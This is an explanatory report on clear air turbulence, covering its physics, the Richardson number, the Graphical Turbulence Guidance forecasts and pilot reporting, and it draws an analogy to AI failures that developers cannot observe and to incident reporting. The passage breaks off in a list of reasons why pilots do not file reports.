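# Clear air turbulence and AI failures that developers cannot see: lessons for warning systems

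## What is clear air turbulence, and why compare AI failures with it?

Clear air turbulence is rough air at flight altitude, outside cloud and away from thunderstorms, that gives pilots little or no visual warning. Much of it forms near jet streams, the narrow bands of fast wind that circle the globe at about the height where airliners cruise. Veazey (1970), in *A Literature Survey of Clear Air Turbulence*, recounts that until late in the Second World War, aviators and meteorologists expected the air to get smoother with altitude. Then crews of high-flying combat aircraft began to report bumps in a clear sky with no obvious cause nearby. Williams and Joshi (2016), in *Clear-Air Turbulence in a Changing Climate*, cite estimates that aircraft spend roughly 3% of their cruising time in light or stronger clear air turbulence, and 1% in moderate or stronger.

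Forecasters on the ground predict where conditions favour clear air turbulence, and pilots who run into it report it to others. Companies that make AI models have a broadly similar problem, since some of their models' failures happen where they cannot see them. Whether they can learn from these practices depends on how clear air turbulence works and how similar the two problems are.

### An encounter over northern Japan

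The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on Japan Airlines flight 514 documents a typical case. On 24 June 2018 a Boeing 777 with 515 people aboard left New Chitose Airport, in northern Japan, for Tokyo. About an hour and a half earlier, the pilots had reviewed the forecast, which showed a jet stream of 150 knots centred at 37,000 feet. At their planned cruising altitude of 30,000 feet, the wind was forecast to change by 6 to 9 knots for every 1,000 feet of height. Pilots who had flown the route between 12:43 and 13:43 had reported weak turbulence or none. The crew therefore decided that the first bumps would probably be light and that they would descend as soon as they felt them, which seems a sensible plan. They told the cabin attendants to watch for sudden shaking from 50 minutes after take-off.

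The turbulence came after about 37 minutes, when the seat belt sign was off and the attendants were working in the cabin. The first jolt was fairly strong, and the pilots began calling air traffic control to request a descent. At the back of the aircraft, an attendant holding a tray for used cups reached for an armrest, as her manual told her to, but a second, worse jolt came before she had a grip, about 15 seconds after the first. In roughly three seconds, the vertical load on the aircraft went from 0.82 g (1 g is ordinary weight) up to 1.50 g, down to 0.31 g and back up to 1.71 g. She felt herself float, then fell and broke her ankle.

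The investigators had to consider whether a storm had caused the turbulence. The aircraft's weather radar had shown no echo, which counts against a rain cloud on the flight path but would prove little on its own. The flight recorder also recorded abrupt changes in wind direction, wind speed and outside temperature when the aircraft shook. A weather analysis for 16:00, four minutes after the accident, showed a layer near the accident location in which the wind changed by 9 to 12 knots per 1,000 feet of altitude. The Japan Transport Safety Board judged it "highly probable" that the aircraft had met clear air turbulence at the side edge of the jet stream, and "probable" that the change of wind with height had become stronger than forecast.

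Neither of the crew's sources was badly wrong. The forecast put the layer in about the right place but was a few knots too low. The earlier pilots may well have described their own air accurately, but the newest report in the briefing was more than two hours old when the jolt came. The crew were still reassured, and the investigators concluded that, because the pilots expected the turbulence to start gently, they very probably did not remind the cabin attendants of the risk as the aircraft approached the layer.

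### Jet streams, the tropopause and wind shear

A jet stream forms where warm and cold air masses meet high in the atmosphere. Its winds typically blow at 80 to 120 knots and can reach 240, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A15F0165*. *Clear Air Turbulence Avoidance* (2016), an advisory circular for pilots from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), places one jet stream at around 50 to 60 degrees of latitude and another at around 30. Both lie between 20,000 and 45,000 feet and are strongest in winter. (The FAA cancelled the circular in 2022, when it moved its weather guidance into a single handbook.) The jets run close to the tropopause, the boundary between the troposphere, where air cools with height, and the stratosphere above, where the cooling stops. Clear air turbulence is most common near that boundary and, over the United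 States, on the poleward side of the jet.

Clear air turbulence is caused by wind shear, a difference in wind speed or direction between one height or place and another. In a steady wind, even one of 150 knots, a plane moves along with the air and the passengers feel nothing. The FAA considered moderate turbulence likely where the wind changes by 5 knots or more per 1,000 feet of height, or by 40 knots or more across 150 miles. The wind shear forecast for Flight 514 exceeded the vertical threshold.

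The rough patches are large but shallow. According to the circular, a typical patch is about 5,000 feet deep and stretches 100 to 300 miles along the wind, but only 50 to 100 miles across it. It can last from half an hour to a day. An airliner flying at 500 miles an hour would cross the width in six to twelve minutes, and the turbulence can vary considerably in strength along the way.

The weather radar in an aircraft's nose misses clear air turbulence because it sends out radio pulses and displays what comes back from raindrops and ice particles. Clear air has no such particles to return a pulse, so the screen stays blank whether the air is smooth or violent. Storer, Williams and Gill (2019), in *Aviation Turbulence*, note that lidar, which uses laser light instead of radio waves, can sense clear air turbulence from other fine particles. They also cite a 2002 calculation that fitting lidar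 to aircraft would cost more than it saved.

Pilots do have some clues. The appearance of thin high cloud occasionally indicates turbulence, and the Japan Transport Safety Board lists signs on the instruments, including a rapid change in wind and a temperature change of 1°C or more per minute. These instruments measure air that the aircraft has already reached, so they can give warning only if the surrounding air changes some way ahead of the worst turbulence.

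### How a smooth layer breaks

The air near a jet stream is usually stable, which means that it resists vertical mixing. If something pushes a parcel of this air upward, the parcel expands, cools, finds itself heavier than its new surroundings and sinks back. It overshoots, rises again and bobs up and down until the motion dies away. Shear works against this resistance. Where a fast layer slides over a slow one, the difference in speed is a store of energy, and a disturbance that can tap it will grow. The sequence goes like this:

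1. A small ripple forms on the boundary between the slow air below and the fast air above. There are always ripples, and most of them die out.
2. Air speeds up as it passes over the crests and slows down over the troughs. Faster flow means lower pressure, so the pressure difference lifts the crests and deepens the troughs. If the shear is strong enough for the stability of the layer, the ripple grows, at first exponentially, by drawing energy from the wind.
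3. The crests reach into the faster air, lean over and roll up like breakers on a beach. Meteorologists call these rolls Kelvin-Helmholtz waves or billows, after the nineteenth-century physicists who worked out the instability.
4. Each roll carries heavy air over the top of light air. That arrangement cannot last. The billow overturns and breaks into eddies, which break into smaller eddies, until friction within the air turns the motion into heat.

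An aircraft passing through at stage four hits irregular updraughts and downdraughts. According to an estimate used by Storer and colleagues, only eddies around 100 metres wide affect it much. An eddy many kilometres wide lifts and lowers the plane too gradually to throw anyone about, and the effects of very small ones cancel out along the wing. In 2023, Yoshimura and colleagues simulated clear air turbulence in enough detail to reproduce the turbulent motion itself, and checked the result against shaking recorded in flight. Yoshimura told Nagoya University that the significant turbulence occupied a limited region, so a pilot who knew where it was could avoid it by changing altitude.

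### The Richardson number

Whether a ripple dies or grows depends on the balance between stability and shear, and the Richardson number expresses that balance as a ratio:

Ri = N² / S²

S is the vertical wind shear, the change in wind speed per metre of height. N measures stability and is the frequency at which a displaced parcel of air bobs up and down. N² is gravity divided by potential temperature, times the rate at which potential temperature rises with height. Potential temperature is the temperature a parcel would have at a standard pressure. Both S and N have units of "per second", so Ri has no units. A high Ri means that stability outweighs shear.

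The theoretical threshold is 0.25, and a rough energy argument shows where it comes from. Suppose two parcels of equal size, one a height Δz above the other, differ in wind speed by ΔU and swap places. Raising the heavier parcel and lowering the lighter one takes N²Δz² of energy per unit of mass. If the two then share their momentum and end up at the same speed, they release ΔU²/4. The swap releases more energy than it takes only if ΔU²/4 is larger than N²Δz². Since S is ΔU/Δz, this means Ri must be below one quarter. In the early 1960s, mathematicians proved that small ripples cannot grow if Ri is above 0.25 throughout the flow. A value below 0.25 permits growth but does not guarantee it.

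Suppose that N² is 0.0001 per second squared and the wind changes by 10 metres per second over 500 metres of height. This N² is fairly ordinary for the upper troposphere, and it means that a displaced parcel of air takes about ten minutes to rise and fall once. Then S is 10/500, or 0.02 per second, S² is 0.0004, and Ri is 0.0001/0.0004 = 0.25, which is the threshold. Ri depends on the square of the shear, so small changes in shear matter. With half the wind change Ri would be 1, and with double it would be about 0.06.

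A change of 10 metres per second over 500 metres is about 12 knots per 1,000 feet in pilots' units, the top of the range in the analysis of the flight 514 accident. The investigators did not publish a stability figure for that air, so the following values, with N² kept at 0.0001, only illustrate the scale.

| Vertical wind shear (knots per 1,000 feet) | Where the figure comes from | Ri |
|---|---|---|
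| 5 | US guidance: moderate turbulence likely | 1.4 |
| 6 | Flight 514 forecast, low end | 0.97 |
| 9 | Forecast, high end; later analysis, low end | 0.43 |
| 12 | Later analysis, high end | 0.24 |

By these numbers, a forecast error of three knots per 1,000 feet is the difference between a layer that should stay stable and one that can break into turbulence. The top row is more surprising, because US guidance called moderate turbulence likely at a shear where the theory, taken at face value, rules the instability out. The mismatch probably arises because the shear is averaged over 1,000 feet of air. Thin sheets within the layer can have much stronger shear than the average, and turbulence can start when just one of them breaks.

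Passing gravity waves (up-and-down oscillations of stable air, with gravity as the restoring force) can have the same effect. Storer and colleagues describe how these waves lower the Richardson number locally in air that would otherwise stay smooth. The Japan Transport Safety Board investigated another accident, beneath a jet stream, in which a cabin attendant was thrown into the air and seriously hurt. The analysis for that location showed a vertical shear of only 0 to 6 knots, which the Board classed as weak. The Board concluded that the aircraft had very probably met strong turbulence that was local and temporary.

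The classical ratio also counts only the change of wind with height. Near a jet stream, the wind changes sharply from side to side too, which can contribute to turbulence. Foudad, Teixeira and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalized Richardson Number Diagnostic for Turbulence in the Free Atmosphere*, added the horizontal terms and compared the old and new versions with more than 247 million automatic reports from airliners. The new version was better at distinguishing rough air from smooth at every intensity they tried. So the threshold of a quarter is sound theory for a thin layer of air, but a much weaker guide for forecasters, who usually have only coarse data about the atmosphere.

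### Mountains and distant storms

Jet-stream shear is the best understood source of clear air turbulence, but mountains and thunderstorms can also cause it. Wind crossing a mountain range sets off waves that travel upward and can break at cruising height. Storer and colleagues report that moderate or stronger turbulence of this kind typically needs ground above 1.5 kilometres and a low-level wind within 30 degrees of perpendicular to the range. The top of a strong thunderstorm overshoots its natural level and falls back, creating waves that can cause turbulence well away from the cloud.

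This blurs the definition a little. In 1966 a US national committee excluded turbulence in or next to visible storm cloud from its definition of clear air turbulence, but a wave that has travelled far enough breaks in air that looks clear. Lee and Sprenger (2025), in *Clear-air turbulence derived from in situ aircraft observation*, identified 4,880 events of moderate or greater turbulence that airliners had measured in mostly clear air between 2019 and 2022, and matched about 70% of them to two large-scale weather patterns. An anonymous referee welcomed the work but cautioned that local turbulence may have a distant trigger. Most of the events lay over the United States and along the main flight corridors of the North Atlantic and western North Pacific, where there are also many aircraft to measure turbulence.

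### The comparison with AI failures

A pilot report, or PIREP, is a pilot's short report of weather met in flight, shared with controllers, forecasters and other pilots. The FAA treats altitude and aircraft type as essential in turbulence reports. The type matters because a small aircraft shakes more than a large one in the same air. The eddy dissipation rate, or EDR, measures how fast turbulent motion in the air is losing its energy, so it does not depend on the aircraft. By convention, the reported figure is the cube root of that rate.

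An AI developer makes a model, and a deployer uses it in a product or an organisation, though one company may do both. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a near miss is one in which it could have caused harm but did not.

This report compares clear air turbulence with AI failures because in both cases the party that issues the warnings is not where people meet the hazard. A forecaster works on the ground with a model of the atmosphere too coarse to represent a 100-metre eddy, and someone in the aircraft is usually the first to know that a forecast was wrong. The FAA's manual for pilots, as reproduced in Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded*, says that the best available information on clear air turbulence "must come from pilots". An AI developer likewise tests a model before release and publishes its known weaknesses. A hospital or a law firm then uses the model on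 records that the developer may have no right to see or may never look at. If the model fails there, the people at the hospital or firm are the ones in a position to notice.

Good warnings don't always prevent injuries. On 30 December 2015, turbulence near Anchorage injured 21 passengers on an Air Canada flight. The crew had learned almost three hours ahead that occasional severe turbulence was forecast where a jet stream crossed the coastal mountains. They also had reports from another Air Canada aircraft 90 minutes in front, and they had the cabin secured about 35 minutes before they reached the area. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that most of the injured passengers knew they had to wear their seat belts and had chosen not to.

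People who write about AI incidents often borrow from aviation's confidential systems for reporting safety problems, such as the well-known one NASA runs. The comparison with turbulence reporting is this report's own, and later sections test it. There are reasons to doubt it. The physics of air stays the same, whereas developers replace their models every few months, and nobody has an equivalent of the Richardson number for AI systems. A pilot also cannot miss a severe jolt, but someone who receives a fluent, mistaken answer from an AI model may never find out that there was anything to report.

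## How is turbulence forecast when weather models cannot resolve it?

Forecasters calculate the Richardson number from a weather model's winds and temperatures, so its accuracy depends on theirs. A model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates a single wind, temperature and humidity for each. In 2003, the boxes in the model used for US turbulence forecasts were about 20 kilometres wide. The eddies that shake an airliner are about 100 metres across, so even a perfect run of that model could not represent them. Forecasters therefore predict the conditions in which turbulence tends to form, and use past reports from aircraft to estimate how rough the air is likely to be in those conditions.

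### What a coarse grid hides

The model behind the newest US forecasts has boxes 3 kilometres wide, still 30 times the width of a 100-metre eddy. Boxes 30 metres wide would only just show such an eddy, and the model would need 10,000 times as many columns of them. It would also need time steps about 100 times shorter, so it would need about a million times as much computing even without extra layers. Researchers can do something like this for one episode over a small area, as Yoshimura and colleagues did, but no weather service can do it for a continent every hour. Sharman, Tebaldi and colleagues (2006), in *An Integrated Approach to Mid- and Upper-Level Turbulence Forecasting*, saw no prospect of routinely forecasting such small motions directly, and Foudad and colleagues took the same view twenty years later.

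Averaging also hides thin layers of strong shear. In the earlier worked example, the wind changes by 10 metres per second across a layer 500 metres thick, and the Richardson number is 0.25. Suppose 500 metres of equally stable air with no shear lies on top of that layer, and the model has only one value for the whole kilometre. The wind then changes by 10 metres per second over 1,000 metres, so S is 0.01 per second, S² is 0.0001, the same as N², and Ri is 1. That value indicates safely stable air, although the lower half is on the verge of breaking up. Forecasters cannot detect the weak layer from the average, because a kilometre of evenly sheared air can also have an Ri of 1.

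Current models have thinner layers than this. The European model described in *Forecasting clear-air turbulence* (Bechtold, Bramberger and colleagues, 2021) has layers roughly 300 metres deep at cruising height. But the sheets of air that break can be thinner too.

Forecasting is possible because the small eddies seem to get most of their energy from much larger motions, which a model can represent. A front or jet stream sharpens the shear over hundreds of kilometres, and the energy passes down through smaller and smaller eddies. How the energy gets all the way down is less clear. Sharman and colleagues list this gap among the main obstacles to better forecasts, and cite simulations in which fronts and storms set off gravity waves that then broke into turbulence.

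### The six steps of Graphical Turbulence Guidance

The main US system, Graphical Turbulence Guidance (GTG), became operational in March 2003. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) and US government scientists developed it with money from the FAA. Its raw material is a set of diagnostics, quantities that a computer can calculate from a model's winds and temperatures and that tend to take extreme values where aircraft meet turbulence. No single diagnostic is very reliable, so GTG combines about ten. The second version, as Sharman and colleagues describe it, works like this:

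1. Compute the diagnostics. At every grid point, GTG calculates ten of them above 20,000 feet and nine between 10,000 and 20,000 feet. The upper set includes the Richardson number. Both sets include Turbulence Index 1, which multiplies the vertical wind shear by the rate at which the horizontal wind stretches and skews a patch of air. The developers tried as many as 40 diagnostics and kept those that performed well without duplicating one another.
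2. Map them to a common scale. Zero means smooth air, 0.25 light turbulence, 0.5 moderate, 0.75 severe and 1 extreme. To find the value of a diagnostic that corresponds to moderate turbulence, the developers took its median at the places where pilots had reported moderate turbulence.
3. Score each diagnostic against pilot reports from within 90 minutes of the model's starting time. GTG leaves out reports close to a lightning strike, since a thunderstorm probably caused that turbulence.
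4. Turn the scores into weights.
5. Multiply each diagnostic by its weight and add up the results, which gives one number between 0 and 1 for each grid point.
6. Project forward. The weather model supplies winds and temperatures for 3, 6, 9 and 12 hours ahead. GTG calculates the diagnostics again from these and combines them with the weights it has just found.

The second step partly compensates for the averaging. The developers match moderate turbulence to a Richardson number of 0.6 and light turbulence to 2, both far above the theoretical 0.25. The kilometre of air in the example, with its average of 1, would score 0.43 on the common scale, a little short of moderate. It would get the same score whether or not it contained a layer about to break, which is one reason to use other diagnostics as well.

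The scoring in step three starts from two figures. The probability of detection is the share of moderate-or-greater reports where the diagnostic had also reached its threshold for turbulence. The second figure is the share of smooth reports that the diagnostic correctly cleared. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives the true skill statistic (TSS), which is 1 for a perfect diagnostic and 0 for one that flags the whole sky. The score is then

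score = (1.1 + TSS) / (1 + f^0.25)

where f is the fraction of the airspace that the diagnostic flags as moderate or worse. The 1.1 keeps the score positive even at the worst possible TSS, which is −1. The denominator penalises a diagnostic for flagging too much sky. Sharman and colleagues had measurements from about 85 Boeing 757s over three months, and 99.6% of them fell in the lowest band of intensity. They concluded that moderate or worse turbulence should fill 1% of the upper air at most.

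The weights are proportional to the squares of the scores and add up to 1:

weight of one diagnostic = its score² / sum of all the squared scores

Squaring favours the better diagnostics only slightly. The average weights at upper levels in 2003 ranged from 0.085 to 0.119, and ten equal weights would have been 0.1 each, so GTG was close to a plain average. This probably explains why a version with fixed weights forecast about as well six hours ahead as the version that updated them every three hours. Fixed weights are also convenient at night, when few pilots are flying and a three-hour window may hold fewer than ten reports.

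Step six assumes that whatever is producing turbulence now will still be producing it when the forecast applies. That looks optimistic for a 12-hour forecast. Sharman and colleagues cite one estimate that a patch of turbulence has at most an even chance of lasting more than six hours.

### The 2003 test

GTG's developers tested it by comparing a year of six-hour forecasts for the air above 20,000 feet with 49,703 pilot reports. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which covers every threshold a forecaster might choose for issuing a warning. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen report of rough air had a higher forecast value than a randomly chosen report of smooth air. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. GTG with fixed weights scored 0.852, higher than any single diagnostic. It scored 0.792 between 10,000 and 20,000 feet, where there were far fewer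 reports to learn from.

The official forecasts at the time were advisories called AIRMETs. Forecasters at the National Weather Service drew them as areas on a map, each valid for up to six hours. A place is either inside an advisory or outside it, so there is no threshold to vary and no curve to measure, only one pair of detection figures. At its own threshold for moderate turbulence, GTG compares with them as follows:

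| Six-hour forecasts above 20,000 feet, 2003 | Moderate-or-greater reports detected | Smooth reports cleared | Airspace flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG, fixed weights | 52.7% | 92.6% | 7.1% |
| Official advisories | 50.1% | 85.2% | 13.4% |
| Richardson number alone | 59.1% | 83.2% | 18.0% |

GTG detected slightly more turbulence than the advisories while flagging about half as much airspace. The comparison was a little unfair to the advisories, because each was a simple shape that had to stay valid for hours. The Richardson number detected more turbulence than either, but it flagged nearly a fifth of the airspace. A team from US agencies and the aviation industry had recommended detecting 80% of moderate-or-greater turbulence and correctly identifying 85% of smooth air. None of the three methods met that target, and Sharman and colleagues wrote that neither computers nor experienced human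 forecasters could reach it.

### GTG since 2003

Later versions have kept the basic method. They now output an eddy dissipation rate, as Sharman and Pearson proposed in *Prediction of energy dissipation rates for aviation turbulence* (2017), so that one forecast can serve every type of aircraft. The third version also used automatic measurements from aircraft to set its weights, according to NCAR's *Graphical Turbulence Product (GTG-3)*. Wandishin, Paulik and colleagues found in *Assessment of the Graphical Turbulence Guidance, Version 3 (GTG3)* (2014) that this version could detect as many moderate-or-greater events as the official advisories while flagging only a third as much airspace.

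The fourth version went into service on 30 March 2026 (National Weather Service, *Implementation of the Domestic Aviation Forecast System (DAFS) v1.0*, 2026). It runs on the 3-kilometre model instead of the third version's 13-kilometre grid, and produces forecasts for every hour up to 18 hours ahead. It also covers turbulence inside storm clouds for the first time and has separate calibrations for the troposphere and the stratosphere.

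GTG is also used outside the United States. Two World Area Forecast Centres, in London and Washington, supply forecasts for international flights. *Global Graphical Turbulence Guidance (G-GTG) for World Area Forecast System (WAFS) Upgrade* (Kim, Sharman and colleagues, 2018) describes a global GTG that combines the British and American weather models, for planning flights 6 to 36 hours ahead. Both centres now use it and blend their results, according to ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency.

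### The 2026 Richardson number study

Sharman and his colleagues had tens of thousands of pilot reports to test their forecasts with. Foudad and colleagues had 247,730,014 automatic ones, which airliners flying above 8 kilometres sent at one-minute intervals between 2017 and 2024. Their new index adds horizontal wind changes to the bottom of the Richardson number:

Ri(new) = N² / (S² + 5000 × (Div² + Def²))

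Div is the rate at which the horizontal wind spreads the air out or squeezes it together. Def, the deformation, is the rate at which the wind stretches and skews the air. The 5,000 represents how much more strongly turbulence mixes momentum sideways than vertically in stable air. The researchers tried values from 50 to a million, and those between 1,000 and 10,000 worked well.

The multiplier has to be large because horizontal changes in wind are spread over long distances. If the wind changes by 20 metres per second across 200 kilometres, the horizontal shear is 0.0001 per second, and its square is 0.00000001. Multiplied by 5,000, that becomes 0.00005, half the vertical term for the averaged kilometre of air in the earlier example. Adding it lowers the Richardson number of that air from 1 to 0.67.

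Foudad and colleagues counted a report as moderate or greater turbulence if the eddy dissipation rate was at least 0.20. For each index, they chose the warning threshold that gave the highest TSS. With a threshold of about 1.3, the new index detected 76.2% of events and correctly cleared 79.3% of non-events. The classical Richardson number, with a threshold of about 2.2, detected 71.2% and cleared 79.5%. Adding the horizontal terms therefore raised detection by 5 percentage points with almost no increase in false warnings.

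The new index had an AUC of 0.855 and GTG had 0.852, but the two were tested very differently. GTG was forecasting six hours ahead. Foudad and colleagues calculated their index from ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather using a model and observations made at the time. A live forecast would add errors in wind and temperature, so the index would probably do somewhat worse in daily use.

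It also did better over the North Pacific, where the AUC was about 0.89, than over the United States, which supplied nearly half the reports. The US score was especially low in summer, when storms and the waves they set off produce turbulence less closely tied to the jet stream.

ERA5 has boxes about 31 kilometres wide. When the researchers averaged its data into boxes of around 200 kilometres, the AUC fell only from 0.855 to 0.843. The move from 13 kilometres to 3 may therefore not improve forecasts of jet-stream turbulence by much, though it should help with mountains and storms. This is a guess, because the researchers did not test anything finer than 31 kilometres.

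### One flagged report in 350

Detecting 76% of events and clearing 79% of non-events sounds like a good warning. How often the warning comes true also depends on the base rate, and moderate turbulence is rare. Only 192,447 of the reports, or 0.08%, reached the threshold, which is about 1 in 1,290. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Moderate or greater | Below moderate | All reports |
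|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 147,000 | 51.2 million | 51.4 million |
| Not flagged | 46,000 | 196.3 million | 196.3 million |

Of the 51.4 million flagged reports, 147,000 were events, or about 1 in 350. The false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by an event, is therefore 99.7%. The index wrongly flags only a fifth of the calmer air, but calmer air is so common that these false alarms far outnumber the correct warnings. For one warning in ten to be correct at the same detection rate, the index would have to leave about 99.5% of non-events unflagged, instead of 79.3%.

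The exact figure depends on what counts as moderate turbulence. Crews also avoid turbulence when they can, which reduces the number of events in the data. Even at the 1% base rate that Williams and Joshi cite, only about 1 in 28 flagged reports would be an event.

Nobody could have made this calculation from voluntary pilot reports, because pilots report rough air much more readily than smooth.

### Machine learning and the base rate

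Machine learning is not new to turbulence forecasting. Sharman and colleagues tried neural networks, decision trees and logistic regression to combine their diagnostics. All three did worse than GTG's simple weights when trained on reports from a single time of day, but the neural network and logistic regression caught up when trained on 14 days' worth of reports. Researchers now have far more data, but some of the impressive published scores look weaker once the base rate is taken into account.

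Gökdeniz and Ülkü (2026), in *Predictive Modeling of High-Altitude Clear Air Turbulence in the United States*, trained several methods on pilot reports from 2022 to 2024, matched with ERA5 data and aircraft details. The best, XGBoost, which adds together the predictions of many small decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.904. It detected 81% of the turbulence, and only 16% of its warnings were false. But their sample had equal numbers of reports of turbulence, including light turbulence, and of smooth air (19,213 each). In the Foudad study, only 0.71% of the automatic reports were of light or greater turbulence. With the same detection and false alarm rates in those conditions, about 96% of the method's warnings would be false.

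Another reason for caution is that Gökdeniz and Ülkü split their reports at random into a training set and a test set, so two reports of the same rough patch could end up in different sets. The most important inputs were longitude and latitude, which would help a program recognise a patch from the training set. A harder test is to predict from forecast data, and Gökdeniz and Ülkü cite a 2020 study by Muñoz-Esparza and colleagues in which machine learning reached an AUC as high as 0.906 six hours ahead. *Advancing Clear-Air Turbulence Detection with Hybrid Predictive Models* (2026) also uses the output of a US forecast model, to predict severe clear air turbulence over southeast Brazil.

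Airlines have begun to use such systems. All Nippon Airways adopted a deep-learning forecast from BlueWX in 2025, after trials with 2,500 of its pilots. *ANA implements AI-based turbulence prediction technology* (King, 2025) gives its accuracy as 86%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the company counted, because even a useless forecast that never predicted moderate turbulence would have been right for 99.92% of the reports in the Foudad study.

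### Routes and seat-belt signs

Each report covers about a minute of flight. Of the minutes that the new Richardson number flagged, about 1 in 350 had moderate or worse turbulence, compared with about 1 in 4,300 of those it did not flag. So flagged air was about 12 times as likely to be rough. The warning can be useful despite its many false alarms, because a flight planner choosing between two routes that cost the same loses nothing by taking the one with less flagged air.

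Flagged minutes made up 21% of the total and contained 76% of the moderate-or-greater turbulence, so a crew that kept the seat-belt sign on during those minutes would have passengers seated for most of the turbulence. This assumes that a live forecast would be as good as the reanalysis and that passengers would obey the sign, which many on the flight near Anchorage did not. A false alarm would keep passengers seated for a few minutes and cause some interruption to the cabin service.

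In *Forecasting Bumpy Skies* (Brotak, 2022), Tammy Flowe, a research meteorologist at the FAA, says that when one aircraft leaves an altitude because of turbulence, those behind often follow. The altitude can then stay effectively closed, possibly for hours, until another flight goes through safely. Pilots at Delta Air Lines had complained that GTG Nowcast, a version of GTG for use in flight, tended to predict worse turbulence than they encountered. Flowe replied that the settings were "arguably the worst case" and that the developers put safety first, since a forecast that was too mild might miss an event that caused an accident.

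A forecast several hours old is a poor guide to whether a pilot should climb or turn on the seat-belt sign in the next ten minutes, so the nowcast takes a GTG forecast for one or two hours ahead and adjusts it every 15 minutes to fit the latest observations, including pilot reports, automatic measurements and radar. Wandishin, Paulik and colleagues (2016) found in *Assessment of the Graphical Turbulence Guidance, Nowcast (GTGN)* that in winter the nowcast had fewer misses and false alarms than the forecast alone. It was still much better when it was 45 minutes old. Delta's pilots had an early version for years before the National Weather Service (2026) put the nowcast on its public aviation website on 30 July 2026.

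GTG's maps show how strong turbulence should be, but they still do not show how likely it is. Flying's *How Do You Interpret an Eddy Dissipation Rate?* cautions readers not to read the strength as a probability. A flight planner who sees "moderate" on the map cannot tell whether the chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 300.

Forecasters can estimate the probability of turbulence by running a weather model many times from slightly different starting points and counting how often turbulence appears. Bechtold and colleagues compared 15 such runs on an 18-kilometre grid with a single run on a 9-kilometre grid. Neither matched the aircraft measurements closely at individual points, but the average of the coarser runs had a correlation of 0.40, against 0.36 for the single finer run. For comparison, forecasts of daily rainfall over tropical land have correlations of 0.2 to 0.4.

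According to the Met Office's *World Area Forecast Centre (WAFC)*, the London and Washington centres plan to publish global forecasts, from 6 to 48 hours ahead, of the chance that the eddy dissipation rate will exceed set thresholds. They intend to introduce these forecasts in November 2027 and make them fully operational a year later.

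## How do pilot reports work, and where do they fail?

Graphical Turbulence Guidance relies on pilot reports for its thresholds, weights and test scores. Crews also use the reports directly to avoid rough air that another aircraft has just met. Both uses require a pilot to make the report, get the details roughly right and give it to someone who passes it on. In 2017 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents, found failures at all three steps.

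### A report of severe turbulence

The NTSB's *Improving Pilot Weather Report Submission and Dissemination to Benefit Safety* (2017) reproduces many real messages, including one about a regional jet over Mississippi. Its parts, in order, are:

| Part of the message | Meaning |
|---|---|
| JAN | Reporting station: Jackson, Mississippi |
| UUA | Urgent report (UA would be routine) |
| /OV MHZ 045050 | Place: 50 nautical miles north-east of the radio beacon MHZ, on a bearing of 045 degrees |
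| /TM 1416 | Time: 14:16 UTC |
| /FL260 | Altitude: about 26,000 feet |
| /TP CRJ2 | Aircraft type: Bombardier CRJ200 |
| /TB SEV 260-280 | Severe turbulence between 26,000 and 28,000 feet |
| /RM ZME | Remarks: the air traffic control centre at Memphis |

Pilots rate turbulence as light, moderate, severe or extreme, based on how the aircraft and the people in it react. The FAA's *Section 6. Weather Information*, part of its standing orders to controllers, classes reports of severe and extreme turbulence as urgent, along with reports of tornadoes, hail and severe icing. Reports of moderate turbulence are routine unless the controller thinks it may be hazardous.

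The message omits whether the jet was in cloud, so a forecaster cannot tell whether this was clear air turbulence. Forecasters told the NTSB that pilots often leave this detail out.

### From the cockpit to other crews

Most pilots radio their reports to an air traffic controller. They can also call a flight service station, which briefs pilots on the weather. Many airline crews can type a message to their company's dispatcher, who helps plan and follow the flight from the ground.

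A controller's first duty is to keep aircraft apart. When there is time, a controller at an en route centre such as Memphis passes a pilot's report to the other aircraft it concerns and to the centre's weather coordinator. Near an airport, the controller passes it to a supervisor. Someone then types it into a national system, where airlines, forecasters and pilots can retrieve it.

An urgent report reaches more people sooner. The FAA order requires controllers to broadcast it if it may affect flights within 150 nautical miles of their area, although airport controllers can choose a limit of 50 miles. The urgent code also sets off an alert at the Aviation Weather Center in Kansas City, where forecasters issue advisories for most of the country. Forecasters told the NTSB that a single report can persuade them to issue an advisory, end one or redraw its boundary. But they did not all give reports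 the same weight, and the NTSB had already asked the National Weather Service for standard guidance on this in its *Safety Recommendation* (2014).

At some facilities in 2016, controllers wrote pilot reports on paper and someone carried them to another desk to be typed in. A representative of the controllers' union called this "sneakernet" and said that staff sometimes had to handle one report four or five times.

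### When controllers must ask

Controllers must ask pilots for reports when moderate or worse turbulence is present or forecast in their area. The same rule applies to thunderstorms, wind shear, icing, low cloud and poor visibility. Staff at flight service stations have a similar duty, but the FAA forbids them to ask a pilot who is in hazardous weather or at a critical phase of flight.

Controllers' requests for reports matter because many pilots don't think to make them but usually answer when asked. In a survey of 189 private pilots by the researcher Stephen Casner, which the NTSB cites, 49% said reporting did not occur to them while they were flying.

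The rule requires controllers to ask only after a forecast or an earlier report has pointed to the area. The answers therefore help to check existing warnings of clear air turbulence, but they are less likely to reveal turbulence that forecasters missed, because nobody has a reason to ask about it until an aircraft has hit it.

Controllers also failed to ask for pilot reports when they should have. Before a fatal crash near thunderstorms in West Virginia in 2014, the controller had a heavy and complex workload and neither asked for reports nor passed them on. A supervisor was sitting nearby with no other duties, unaware that the controller needed help. The quality control manager at the Anchorage centre said most facilities would fail an audit of how they handled reports. Anchorage had passed in 2015, for the first time in more than 20 years.

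### Why pilots do not report

Casner also reviewed five years of reports and found that US pilots filed only about 90 an hour nationwide. The NTSB counted about two dozen for one hour in July 2016.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) surveyed about 700 pilots in 2016, and 83% called pilot reports very or extremely important to safety. But 81% said they rarely or never filed one when the weather matched the forecast, and 76% rarely or never reported good conditions. Most respondents flew privately, so the survey is only indirect evidence about airline crews, who spend far more time near the jet streams.

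The NTSB found several reasons for the silence:

- **Purpose.** Many pilots believe that reports are mainly for bad weather, or for weather that nobody expected.
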